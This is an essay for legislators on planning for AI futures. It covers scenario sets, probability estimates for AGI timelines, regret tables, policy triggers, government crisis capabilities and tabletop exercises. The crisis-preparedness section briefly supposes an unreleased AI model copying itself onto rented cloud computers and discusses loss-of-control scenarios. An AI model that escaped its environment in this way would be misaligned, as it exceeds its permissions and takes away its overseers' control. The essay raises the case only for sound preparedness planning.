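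The main objection to these sets is that a legislator will supply the missing probabilities herself, because she has a limited budget and has to vote yes or no. She may choose the scenario that resembles this week's news or the one that suits her party, or she may treat them all as equally likely.

Estimating the chance of a slowdown by counting scenarios gives strange results, because the answer depends on how each team divided up the future. Two of the five British scenarios involve a slowdown, which would make the chance 40%. Two of the OECD paper's four involve a slowdown or a halt, which would make it 50%. In the think tank's set, only Plateau has progress running into a technical ceiling, which would make it 20%. If the British office had merged Slow Burn and Open Frontier, its figure would have fallen from 40% to 25% without any new evidence about AI.

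Some scenario sets contain judgments about likelihood even though they don't assign likelihoods to their scenarios. GO-Science puts estimates of likelihood outside its scope, but one of its key findings is that a few companies will probably continue to dominate the most advanced AI. That finding counts against Open Frontier, the scenario in which many companies and countries compete. CFG considered assigning likelihoods and decided against it, but one of its main points is that "Non-disruptive AI scenarios are unlikely".

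Hobbs and colleagues assigned no probabilities either, but they asked their specialists what level of performance to expect in 2030. The answers matched the Progress Slows and Progress Continues scenarios, although some specialists also thought the extremes were plausible. A busy legislator would find this very useful, but it appears near the end of the main text and not in the executive summary.

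Foresight teams have good reasons for not assigning probabilities to their scenarios. The specialists told Hobbs and colleagues that they had little confidence in their own predictions. CFG wanted readers to think through each future, and readers could use a low probability for Take-off as an excuse to skip it. Some policies also make sense whatever the probabilities are. GO-Science found that better AI skills, less biased systems and closer international cooperation would help in all five of its first scenarios.

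Those measures are fairly easy to support, but the same document lists harder choices, such as whether developers should let anyone download and modify their best models. Openness could speed up innovation and reduce the dominance of a few large companies, but it could also give criminals access to a dangerous system. To weigh those outcomes, a legislator needs at least a rough idea of how likely each one is.

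### The same dispute over climate

Climate scientists argued 25 years ago about whether to say how likely each scenario was. In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, published 40 scenarios of future greenhouse gas emissions without saying which were more likely. In 2001 it used them to project warming of 1.4 to 5.8°C by 2100. The two ends of that range call for very different policies, and governments had no official estimate of how likely either was.

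The climatologist Stephen Schneider thought it was a mistake for specialists not to estimate the odds. In *What is 'dangerous' climate change?* (2001), he argued that people need to assess how likely global warming is before they can combat it, and that if specialists did not do this, people who knew less would. He also knew from experience how little a scientist may be able to tell a legislator. In *The worst-case scenario*, he recalled briefing Senator Bill Bradley with Robert Watson in 1988 on the risk of surprises from rapid climate change. They had hunches about what those surprises might be, but the details were unclear.

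An invented example shows why it matters when scenarios come without probabilities. Suppose there are three emissions paths (low, medium and high) and the climate's response to them could be weak, medium or strong. Warming becomes dangerous in three of the nine combinations: high emissions with a medium or strong response, and medium emissions with a strong one. Someone who treats all nine as equally likely will put the chance of danger at 33%, but equal likelihood is also an assumption that has to be defended. Someone who gives the high path only a 10% chance, splits the rest evenly between the other two, and keeps the three responses equally likely will put it at about 22%.

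Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had worked on the panel's scenarios, replied in *Nature* later in 2001. They argued that scientists can measure probabilities when they can repeat an experiment, but that a society's future happens only once. Each scenario also rests on many assumptions that depend on one another, so nobody can freely swap its parts and multiply their probabilities.

The warning about multiplying is sound, and CFG dropped combinations of answers for much the same reason. But the warning doesn't rule out considered estimates of one-time events. The forecasters in the international report's pilot study gave such estimates for AI progress, and a legislator can learn something from them.

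Probabilities would be more useful for groups of scenarios than for individual ones. Scoring six uncertainties from 1 to 5 allows 15,625 combinations, so the exact combination in Slow Burn will almost certainly not occur, and giving its tiny probability would tell a legislator nothing useful. GO-Science expects the real future to mix elements of several scenarios. Every scenario also assumes no new British policy, so estimating its probability would partly mean guessing what Parliament will do. It would be much easier to estimate whether AI progress will slow, continue or take off, since Britain has limited influence over that. The office already groups its five scenarios under those three headings and could give a probability for each heading without changing the stories.

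### How a high-end scenario became "business as usual"

About a decade after Schneider's article, climate researchers adopted four standard pathways for greenhouse gases, each named after the extra heat, in watts per square metre, that the gases would trap by 2100. The highest, RCP8.5, described a world that burned huge amounts of coal and had no climate policy. Its developers placed it near the top of the range of no-policy scenarios. Emissions eventually fell in the other three, so researchers often used RCP8.5 to show the result of doing nothing. Many of these researchers, and later journalists, called it "business as usual".

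Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters criticised this habit in *Nature* in 2020. They noted that RCP8.5 required coal use to grow about fivefold by the end of the century and led to nearly 5°C of warming, whereas existing policies pointed to around 3°C. They wanted researchers to label RCP8.5 as an unlikely worst case and to include more plausible pathways in their studies.

Christopher Schwalm, Spencer Glendon and Philip Duffy defended RCP8.5 later that year. They found that total carbon dioxide emissions since 2005 had matched it to within 1%, and argued that it was still useful for planning up to mid-century. Their finding doesn't justify the label, because the four pathways differ much less in their early years than by 2100.

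Schneider's supporters can cite RCP8.5 as a case in which readers were given no odds and reached a misleading conclusion. Defenders of scenarios without probabilities can reply that researchers gave the scenario a bad name, and that a few words such as "unlikely worst case" would have been enough. Hausfather and Peters' remedy relied largely on such wording, so a foresight unit could adopt it without producing precise percentages.

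Readers could misunderstand the AI sets in the same way. "Progress Continues" sounds like the default, whatever Hobbs and colleagues intended. Take-Off assumes no new British policy, much as RCP8.5 assumed no climate policy. A campaigner could easily quote Take-Off as what experts expect if Parliament does nothing. GO-Science warns in its foreword that the scenarios are not predictions, but the warning is missing from the short summary of Take-Off, which is the part most likely to end up in a legislator's briefing.

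## The case for stating probabilities

A legislator who has read about the Take-Off scenario still has to decide how much to spend on preparing for it. Forecasters argue that anyone who warns her about a scenario should also tell her how likely they think it is, because otherwise she cannot weigh the danger against the cost of preparing.

Suppose a sudden acceleration in AI would cost a legislator's state $20 billion, and a $1 billion programme would halve the loss. The programme would save $10 billion if the acceleration came and nothing otherwise, so it is worth its cost if the chance is above 10%. That threshold falls between the two estimates in the pilot study that Bengio and colleagues describe, 20% from specialists in AI forecasting and 8% from superforecasters, so she would fund the programme only if she believed the specialists. The estimates rose to 18% when forecasters assumed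 that AI systems were already beating human researchers on month-long projects, so news of such systems should change the vote of a legislator who sides with the superforecasters.

Some risk managers decide in advance how likely a catastrophe must be before they act. Many of their frameworks treat a 10% chance within five years as intolerable and would normally require action, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. The article covers an MIT study, published in June 2026, in which 272 experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. But the study counted either a million deaths or $100 billion in losses as a catastrophe, and a legislator might pay very different amounts to prevent each.

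Probabilities also make it possible to hold forecasters to account. Hinton, for example, warned that senators had about a year to act. If nothing terrible has happened by 2028, he can say that the chance to act passed without anyone noticing, and nobody can show that he was wrong. Forecasters who give probabilities can check themselves with the Brier score, which can't be calculated for a claim that something "could" happen. The score is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who gives an event 80% scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. A lower average over many forecasts is better.

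The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that runs forecasting studies, wrote in a report that it started a panel on AI because earlier surveys rarely fully quantified people's opinions, "hampering policy guidance and evaluation" (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025).

### Where the numbers on AI come from

Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, which includes AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters, answered questions about AGI. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of a person. A footnote gives a different definition, in which AI beats the top human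 performance on the vast majority of such tasks. AI could meet the first definition well before it beat the best lawyer or accountant.

Metaculus is a website where anyone can enter forecasts. It combines them and scores them once the answer is clear. In July 2026, its list of AGI questions showed combined forecasts of August 2028 for "weakly general AI", from about 1,800 forecasters, and October 2032 for the "first general AI system", from about 1,900. To count as weakly general, a single system has to pass several tests, including playing an old video game, *Montezuma's Revenge*, and holding a conversation in which judges try to tell it from a person. The second question adds a longer conversation test and requires the system to assemble a model car, but neither tests whether AI can do a lawyer's job.

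Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. Researchers answered its fourth survey in December 2024, and it released the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, reports that AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and analysed 1,580 responses after removing people it had invited by mistake. Researchers at the leading AI companies were probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, written before these results came out, defends the survey and attributes critics' low opinion of the method to misunderstandings.

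| Who answered, and when | What has to happen | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute experts, spring 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AI outperforms 90th-percentile professionals at non-physical work | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| Superforecasters on the same panel | The same | 2047, if it happens before 2100 |
| Metaculus users, July 2026 | One system passes a set of tests, including a conversation and a video game | August 2028 |
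| Metaculus users, July 2026 | One system passes harder tests, including assembling a model car | October 2032 |
| AI Impacts' researchers, December 2024 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 |
| AI Impacts' researchers, December 2024 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | 2098 |

### From 80% and 2050 to 40%

The median expert on the institute's panel gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Panelists also estimated when this would happen if it did, and their median answer was 2050. A busy reader could easily take this to mean that experts see an even chance of AGI by 2050.

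The panel's estimates imply a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, lower than the 50% chance they give if AGI comes this century. Out of 100 possible futures, the panel recognises AGI before 2100 in 80, and by 2050 in half of those, or 40. On the same condition, the panel put a quarter of the probability before 2039 and three-quarters before 2065. Multiplying each by 80% gives a 20% chance by 2039 and 60% by 2065, so the overall chance reaches 50% around 2057.

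These figures are only illustrative, because they come from multiplying the median answer to one question by the median answer to another, and different people may have given those two answers. Suppose three experts put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 95%, 80% and 30%, and the chance that it comes by 2050, if it comes at all, at 90%, 30% and 50%. The medians are 80% and 50%, which again multiply to 40%. But the three experts' own chances of AGI by 2050 are about 86%, 24% and 15%, with a median of 24%. To get the right answer, the institute would have to multiply each person's two numbers and then take the median.

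The people who publish such figures can misread them too. In its first report on the panel, the Forecasting Research Institute said that experts gave a 23% chance to a scenario of rapid progress by 2030. The question had asked what share of the panel would choose that scenario in 2030 as the best description of events. An expert certain that 23% of her colleagues would choose it would give it no chance of winning a majority. titotal, who had criticised the *AI 2027* timeline model, explained the problem in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. The institute corrected both its report and the post announcing it, *Introducing LEAP*.

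### How wording moves the date

AI Impacts' 2023 survey is the best evidence that experts' answers depend on how the question is framed. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked some of their 2,778 researchers about "high-level machine intelligence", when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They asked others about "full automation of labor", when machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply. The combined forecasts gave an even chance of the first by 2047 and of the second by 2116.

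The 69-year gap between the dates for tasks and occupations is very strange, because an occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Grace and colleagues do not know what caused the gap, but they point out that only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations also came after several others about particular jobs, including one that asked each researcher to think of a job that machines would be among the last to take over. Someone who has just thought of such a job may well give a later date.

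*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review for decision-makers, offers the simpler explanation that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability. But both questions included the instruction to "think feasibility, not adoption". The researchers who answered may have ignored it, but a legislator who relied on the review would think the second question was about adoption, which it expressly excluded.

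Researchers also gave later dates when the question named a year instead of a probability. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reports that half of those who answered the question about tasks estimated how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance, and their median answer was 20. The other half estimated the chance that it would happen within 20 years, and their median answer was 30%, so a campaigner could truthfully quote either 50% or 30% for the same period.

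Adamczewski pooled the answers about tasks and occupations and used the median instead of the mean. This gave a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He advises against reporting only the 50% year and would also show how much the experts disagree. For 2048, the middle half of their estimates ranged from 1% to 60%. Pooling gives readers one result, so they can't pick whichever date they like, but it assumes that both questions were about the same thing. He is only moderately confident that pooling is an improvement.

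The gap has narrowed since then, but it was still 56 years in the survey that AI Impacts published in 2026, with dates of 2042 for tasks and 2098 for occupations.

Estimates also depend on who is asked. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers a group of forecasters, many of them early in AI careers. Half of them expected the same "high-level machine intelligence" by 2030. A looser definition can bring the date forward to the present. In October 2026, Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers about a system that could do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. In that small sample, 22.3% said it already existed, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*.

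Forecasts of harm need the same care. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 62% chance of a major AI-driven disaster by 2050. The threshold was 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, so a single plane crash caused by AI could qualify.

### Words with fixed meanings

Many officials dislike giving numbers, and some organisations have tried to fix the meaning of words instead. Sherman Kent, who ran the office that wrote the CIA's main estimates, explained the need for this in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964). In 1951 his office had written that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Kent had meant odds of about 65%, but when he asked the colleagues who had agreed to the phrase, their figures ranged from 20% to 80%.

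The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) defines "likely" as at least 66%, "very likely" as at least 90% and "virtually certain" as at least 99%. American intelligence analysts, under a 2015 directive, use "likely" for 55–80%, and their British counterparts use it for 55–75%. Each scale keeps usage consistent within an organisation, but the scales differ from one another. The 40% chance of AGI by 2050 would be "unlikely" in an American intelligence report, "about as likely as not" in an IPCC report and a "realistic possibility" in a British intelligence report. A legislator who sits on both an intelligence committee and a climate committee may have learned two meanings for the same word. Printing the number next to the word would solve this, and would also help with readers' habit of giving such words their own meanings.

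### How sure the forecaster is

A legislator can't judge from a probability alone how good the evidence for it is. A fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, and a forecaster who knows nothing about a bill may also give it a 50% chance of passing. One phone call could change the estimate for the bill, whereas further study of the coin would not change its probability.

Before the raid that killed Osama bin Laden in 2011, officials gave President Obama estimates ranging from about 30 or 40% to 95% that bin Laden was in the compound. Obama concluded that it was a coin flip. *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (Jeffrey Friedman and Richard Zeckhauser, 2015) argues that the officials had confused how likely it was with how much they trusted the evidence, and that Obama could have combined their estimates into a single probability and assessed the quality of the evidence separately.

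*Analytic Confidence and Political Decision-Making* (2018) divides confidence into three parts: how reliable the evidence is, how widely reasonable people differ, and how much the estimate might change with new information. In its tests, national security professionals judged risky decisions differently depending on which part they heard about.

For a legislator, the most useful part of a forecast is probably how much it has changed, because that bears on whether to wait. The AI Impacts date for machines that can do every task moved by 13 years between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and by another five by the end of 2024. An estimate that moves this fast is a reason to put a review date in a bill, but a poor reason to delay the bill unless the legislator expects new evidence to settle the matter before waiting does too much harm.

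The IPCC reports confidence separately from likelihood, based on the amount and quality of the evidence and how far experts agree. Under its 2010 guidance, authors generally state a likelihood only when their confidence is high. By that rule, they would probably refuse to assign a likelihood to most long-range AI forecasts, even though people who want numbers for AI often admire the IPCC's scale.

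### The charge of false precision

A figure like "40%" looks like a measurement, even if it is only someone's guess. Critics of numerical forecasts say a vaguer phrase would be more honest because forecasters cannot tell 40% from 45%.

Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) tested whether precise probabilities carry information that verbal scales lose in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*. They took 888,328 forecasts about world politics from a tournament funded by the American intelligence agencies and rounded them to match verbal scales, including the one that intelligence analysts use. On that scale, a 6% chance and a 19% chance are both "very unlikely", though one is about three times the other. Rounding made the forecasts less accurate, which would not have happened if forecasters had been making up the extra detail. The best forecasters lost the most accuracy.

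The tournament results are strong evidence that precision helps on questions like the ones it asked. The forecasters were volunteers, many of whom had practised and received regular scores, and most questions had an answer within about a year. Precision helped even when deadlines were not very short, but a long deadline in that tournament meant months. Nobody has a scored record on questions with a 25-year deadline about a technology that does not exist yet, so the study cannot show whether 40% is better than "perhaps" for AGI by 2050.

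The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue against basing policy on estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction in AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. Astronomers can estimate how often huge asteroids will strike from physics and the many smaller strikes on record. Nobody has comparable cases or a tested theory for extinction by AI, and forecasters' estimates vary widely. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates for this century ranged from 0.25% to 12%, and the median superforecaster said 0.38%.

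A good record on other questions would not settle who is right. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster who is perfect except that she never goes below 1%, even for events with a one-in-a-million chance. They calculate that detecting her error with the Brier score would take about a trillion forecasts. They also argue that a government must give people reasons for restricting their freedom, and that a number from someone's intuition isn't a reason. That objection is hard to answer if the number is given without reasons. But a legislator who votes against the restriction is also relying on a probability, and her opponents could challenge it more easily if she stated it.

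*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by a product manager at Metaculus, argues that probabilities let people track who is consistently accurate about AI and that they work well alongside scenarios. The argument is more convincing for AI progress over the next year than for extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel also predicted the longest software task AI would be able to finish with an 80% success rate by the end of 2026, which anyone can check in January. The median expert said 3.4 hours. By 8 May, according to the institute, METR had already measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Such checks can reveal a forecaster's habits, but someone good at predicting next year's test scores may still be bad at predicting 2050.

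Forecasters could reasonably give long-term probabilities as wide ranges, such as 25–50% for AGI by 2050, and say how they arrived at them. If a programme is worth its cost whenever the chance of AGI by 2050 is above 10%, a legislator would vote for it at either end of that range.

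## The case for starting from the decision

A legislator who would vote the same way at either end of a forecaster's range doesn't need a better forecast. For this reason, analysts of robust policy start with the bills a legislature could pass, look for the futures in which each would fail, and discuss probabilities only where they would change the vote.

Lempert (2025) warns in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* that searching for predictions can be counterproductive, and sometimes dangerous, on problems such as climate change. Part of the danger is political. If supporters of the Illinois audits justify them by predicting superintelligence in 2027, opponents may be able to defeat a sound bill just by casting doubt on the date. Members who disagree about the forecast might still agree on the bill if someone showed them that it would do reasonably well in the futures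 each of them expects.

The method grew out of an argument at RAND, where analysts in the early 1980s were building computer simulations of war. When a British fleet sailed for the Falkland Islands in April 1982, sceptics challenged the modellers to predict how the fighting would go. The modellers declined, saying their simulations existed to provide insight. The sceptics wondered what use insight was from a model nobody would trust to predict. Lempert later argued that the better question was whether the simulations could help the British decide which forces to bring.

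### How robust decision making works

The method, which Lempert and his colleagues call robust decision making, begins with a list of options. In an early example from 2000, Robalino and Lempert compared four ways of dealing with greenhouse gases: do nothing, tax carbon, subsidise clean technology, or combine the tax with the subsidy.

The analysts then run every option through many futures. Robalino and Lempert's computer model had 30 uncertain inputs, including how fast clean technology would get cheaper and how much damage warming would do. They chose 1,611 combinations of inputs that varied as widely as possible while still reproducing the economic history of 1950 to 2000. Emissions in the middle of this century differed by up to a factor of ten between these futures.

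Next they look for the conditions under which each option fails. Doing nothing and relying on subsidies alone were consistently worse than the other two options. The tax alone did best if new technology spread easily and warming did little damage, and the combination did best otherwise. Wrongly choosing the combination also did little harm, while wrongly choosing the tax alone did a lot. A politician could therefore choose between the two without forecasting the climate in 2050, by deciding whether she was at least modestly worried about slow adoption or serious damage.

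Finally, the analysts revise the options and look again for futures in which the revised options fail. While writing their paper, Robalino and Lempert used a computer to search for futures that would contradict their conclusion, and they found none.

Nobody has a model of AI progress comparable to Robalino and Lempert's, which they could check against fifty years of data on growth and energy. Many governments cannot afford to build such a model even for well-studied subjects. Anyone who applies the method to AI has to replace most of the computer runs with judgement, which makes the result easier to dispute, but the reasoning still works on a small scale.

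### A regret table

A policy's regret in a given future is how much worse it does than the best available policy in that future. Under the minimax-regret rule, a legislator chooses the policy whose largest regret is smallest.

Suppose a state is considering three laws. Under the publication law, developers publish their own safety tests. Under the audit law, outside auditors check those tests every year. Under the inspection law, the state employs permanent inspectors who can stop the release of a model. The table gives the net benefit of each law in millions of dollars, compared with passing no law, with its regret in brackets. The numbers are invented for illustration.

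| Law | Progress stalls | Progress continues | Progress accelerates | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publication | 10 (0) | 20 (40) | 30 (130) | 130 |
| Audits | 0 (10) | 60 (0) | 40 (120) | 120 |
| Inspectors | −40 (50) | 40 (20) | 160 (0) | 50 |

A legislator who plans for the middle trajectory will choose audits, which do best if progress continues. If she uses the minimax-regret rule, she will choose inspectors, which are never more than $50 million worse than the best law for whichever trajectory occurs. If she wants the best worst-case result, she will choose publication, which gains at least $10 million whatever happens. The same nine results can justify any of the three laws, so she still has to decide which kind of mistake she most wants to avoid.

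She can also find out how much the probabilities matter. If she splits the chance of no acceleration evenly between the other two trajectories, inspectors have the higher expected benefit whenever the chance of acceleration is above 20%. Her committee can then debate whether it is above 20%, which is easier than agreeing on an exact figure.

The choice of inspectors depends heavily on their estimated value of $160 million in a period of rapid progress, which is the hardest number in the table to estimate. If they were worth only $80 million, the largest regret for audits would fall to $40 million and audits would become the minimax-regret choice. An analyst who presents such a table to a committee should say how much each number would have to change to alter the choice.

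The legislator might also revise the options. Suppose the state starts with audits, trains a small reserve of inspectors, and sends them in only if progress accelerates. This law might yield −5, 55 and 120, which is a little less than audits in the slower futures and less than inspectors in the fastest one, because the reserve would start late. Its regrets are 15, 5 and 40. Its largest regret is smaller than that of any law in the table, although it isn't the best law in any future. This result depends on the state noticing the acceleration in time.

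### Triggers

A trigger is an observable event or measurement that people agree in advance will set off a policy step. Robalino and Lempert used triggers to end their imaginary subsidy. It would stop once the clean technology won a large enough market share, or if the technology failed to reach a minimum share within a set number of years.

The Illinois bill's duties apply to a developer once its revenue passes $500 million. Accountants can measure revenue, so this trigger leaves little to argue about. But revenue is only loosely related to danger, and a small firm with a very capable model would escape the audits.

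A trigger based on capability would be closer to the danger but much easier to dispute. For example, a law might require inspections once AI agents can finish software jobs that take an engineer eight hours. By METR's figures, agents had passed that mark by February 2026 if they had to succeed 50% of the time, but were still well short of it in May if they had to succeed 80% of the time. The required success rate would therefore have determined whether inspections began. Legislators can set that rate in the bill, but they would also have to specify who chooses the tasks, who runs the test and how much help the agents get.

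AI companies have adopted triggers of their own, called if-then commitments, under which a company takes specified precautions if a model reaches a specified dangerous capability. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) see the appeal of settling who will act, and how, without having to predict when they will need to. But they point out that published thresholds differ substantially between developers and that outsiders cannot reliably confirm that a model has crossed one.

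A company can also rewrite its commitment. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but dropped the pledge in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Mengesha and colleagues add that any slowdown now depends on rivals taking verifiable measures. A legislature could make a trigger harder to withdraw by putting it into law, but it would still need an independent party to test whether the trigger had been met.

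A trigger can be worse than no trigger if people dispute whether it has been met. If the reserve inspectors were never deployed during a period of rapid progress because of an argument about test results, the revised law would yield only about 35, which is the value of the audits minus the cost of the reserve. Its regret would be 125, slightly more than the plain audit law's.

### What a government must be able to do

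Governments can make some preparations without knowing what will cause a crisis. Pandemic influenza topped Britain's national risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the country had not prepared for a disease like COVID-19, which people could spread without symptoms. Mengesha and colleagues, from an AI governance taskforce at Arcadia Impact, use this case to argue that governments should spend less effort ranking crises by likelihood and more building the abilities that many different crises would require.

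Officials cannot say how likely it is that an unreleased AI model will copy itself onto rented cloud computers, but they can work out who would detect it, which agency would take charge and what legal power would let that agency shut the computers down. If nobody has an answer, officials have found a gap that they can fill before anything happens.

Mengesha and colleagues turned this exercise into a procedure. They chose four kinds of crisis: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological threats and cyber attacks. For each kind they picked three yes-or-no features, such as whether someone intended the harm, and looked for a published scenario that fit each combination. When several fit, they kept the most severe. Their library contains 28 scenarios.

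They then drew up a register of 65 government capabilities, each consisting of an action and a target, such as containing an AI system that is already in use. For each capability in each scenario, raters decide whether it meets a need, whether a competent government could use it in time without special preparation, and whether anything could replace it. They also score its effectiveness and its side effects from 1 to 3. A government can sort the results by any rule it prefers. For example, it could look for "no-regret" capabilities, which help in many scenarios and do little harm, or for capabilities that matter only in the worst cases.

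In a pilot, the team rated 13 of the 65 capabilities, once or twice each. All but one would need preparation before a crisis. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 at once, with no substitutes, so a government that lacked one might get little use from the rest. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most ranking rules. The team recommends that governments choose a lead institution for each kind of crisis now, which would cost little. That advice is sensible even without the ratings. A few people's scores for a fifth of the capabilities cannot establish a ranking, and the team does not claim that they do.

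In January 2026, Representatives Bill Foster and Ted Lieu joined security and industry experts to discuss warning signs of more general AI and "no-regrets" steps the government could take, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2026).

Mengesha and colleagues criticise Britain's *AI Scenarios 2030* for exploring possible scenarios but neglecting what a government would have to do in them. GO-Science meant officials to add the policies themselves, so the criticism is fair only if officials don't do so. Mengesha and colleagues also accept that exploring scenarios may be a necessary step. They found that each of their 28 crises could occur in at least two of the five British scenarios. Most fit Take-Off better than Slow Burn, however, so a minister who expects Slow Burn would have less reason to pay for the whole register of crises.

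### Testing a bill against a written story

Few legislators have the staff to rate 65 capabilities, but one aide could run the AI Futures Project's test in an afternoon by writing a plausible story in which a bill makes things better. The group says even one page is better than nothing.

Some proposals turn out to have very little content. Someone who calls for the "democratic, multinational development of AGI" may find, when she tries to write the story, that she has no idea who would build it or how they would vote. Other proposals, such as retraining, depend on a poor comparison with the past. Retraining helped workers replaced by earlier machines because they could move into new kinds of jobs. In a story where AI does all office work, the writer has to say which jobs are left, whether there are enough of them, and how long it takes before AI and robots can do those too.

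A story can also show that a plan depends on people acting against their own interests. Someone writing a story about an AI safety treaty has to explain why the signatories don't look for ways to cheat. One reader of the AI Futures Project's blog objected that every story makes its own unstated assumptions about who may decide and who will obey without being forced. A writer describing the Illinois audits would have to say who reads an alarming report and what that person has the power to do about it.

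Most bills are too modest to change how a superintelligence scenario ends. The group accepts this and suggests that supporters of such a bill look for a scenario in which it does matter, then ask how likely that scenario is and how much they had to change the original to reach it. These are useful questions for a sponsor at a hearing, and she can answer them without technical knowledge.

Writers can grow attached to their own story, so the group recommends policies that would also work in many other plausible worlds. Brookings (2020) warns that planners who use only one scenario are more likely to cling to their first estimate of a risk. An aide who writes a story of rapid progress should therefore also write one of slow progress, especially if some committee members think AI is mostly hype.

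### Tabletop exercises

In tabletop exercises like those behind *AI 2027*, policymakers can make up the story themselves, with a facilitator to tell them what follows from their decisions.

*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) describes 43 sessions of the simulation game Intelligence Rising, held between 2020 and 2024. Players form teams that represent governments and technology companies. Each turn, a team chooses up to two policy actions and divides its research effort without knowing what the other teams are doing. The facilitator then resolves all the moves together. Companies advanced faster than governments could regulate them in most games, and governments tended to react to problems after they appeared. The facilitators also noticed that outcomes depended heavily on cybersecurity and on whether international agreements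 held.

These results partly reflect the game's rules, which Gruetzemacher and colleagues designed so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early. The three facilitators helped create the game, judged the players' moves and wrote the paper, and they acknowledge that this introduces bias. A legislator can use the findings as a list of things that might go wrong, but not as independent evidence that governments will fall behind.

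RAND runs shorter exercises called "Day After AGI", in which a facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025, *Infinite Potential*) describe each scenario as both an acute crisis and a signpost on the way to a world transformed by AI. Rich Girven, one of the organisers, reported 52 sessions in about a year, with nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player hours. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026, *Infinite Potential*) describe ten sessions about the accidental release of a virus designed with AI. The 119 participants included senior government officials.

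*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the exercises most relevant to triggers. In Germany, the Netherlands and France, groups of 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members facing cyber attacks by criminals using FlowGPT, an imaginary AI model with government backing. The officials spent time debating whether the attacks were a national crisis when they should have been responding, and afterwards they wanted thresholds agreed in advance. They also had no trustworthy way to assess the model and had to rely on its developer's account, so they would have struggled to tell whether it had crossed those thresholds. A legislature could help by funding independent testers before it writes a threshold into law.

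Organisers have much less evidence about what players learn. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report the facilitators' impressions and leave evaluating participants to later work. Players mostly came through word of mouth, and at least 39 of the 43 games included people who worked in AI or were training to. The groups that booked games included companies, think tanks and university classes, but the paper lists no legislature among them.

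Players' own accounts would not settle the matter either. People who found a game absorbing are likely to say that it taught them a lot, particularly if the organiser is asking. The keenest players may also be the most likely to answer. *On Capturing the Narrative* (2026) reports that 256 players of a social media wargame for Australian students completed a survey beforehand, but only 83 completed one afterwards. Better evidence would compare what players and similar people who had not played did months later. Researchers have at least measured changes in choices after some scenario workshops, and found that planners moved towards more flexible options.

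Tabletop players also have to rely on the facilitator to say how the public would react. In *WhatIf*, Li, Shirado and colleagues (2026) instead used a simulated crowd of about 12,000 AI-driven characters. Five university emergency planners changed announcements and exits during imaginary disasters and watched the crowd respond, which helped them notice weaknesses in their plans. The simulation has not been checked against real crowds, and a legislature's problem is much less well defined than an evacuation.

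### Who chooses the futures, and how bad they are

Robust planning cannot remove the analyst's influence, because somebody still chooses the futures. The United States once based a national list of emergency capabilities on 15 planning scenarios, 12 of which involved terrorism, so the list was skewed towards terrorism. Mengesha and colleagues admit that their library has the same problem. They weight every scenario equally, so adding a few more biological attacks would raise the ranking of every measure against them. If a member who thinks rapid progress is a fantasy deleted that column from the regret table, audits would have the smallest maximum regret. Analysts can reduce the problem by letting a bill's opponents add futures of their own before anyone sees the results.

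A policy that is useful in every future may be too weak for the worst one. Mobilising institutions was useful across the pilot's scenarios, but the team judged that it could stop a crisis outright in only 4% of them. Containing AI systems already in use could do so in 32%, more than any other measure. A government that adopted only the widely useful measures would be well coordinated but might still be unable to stop a crisis.

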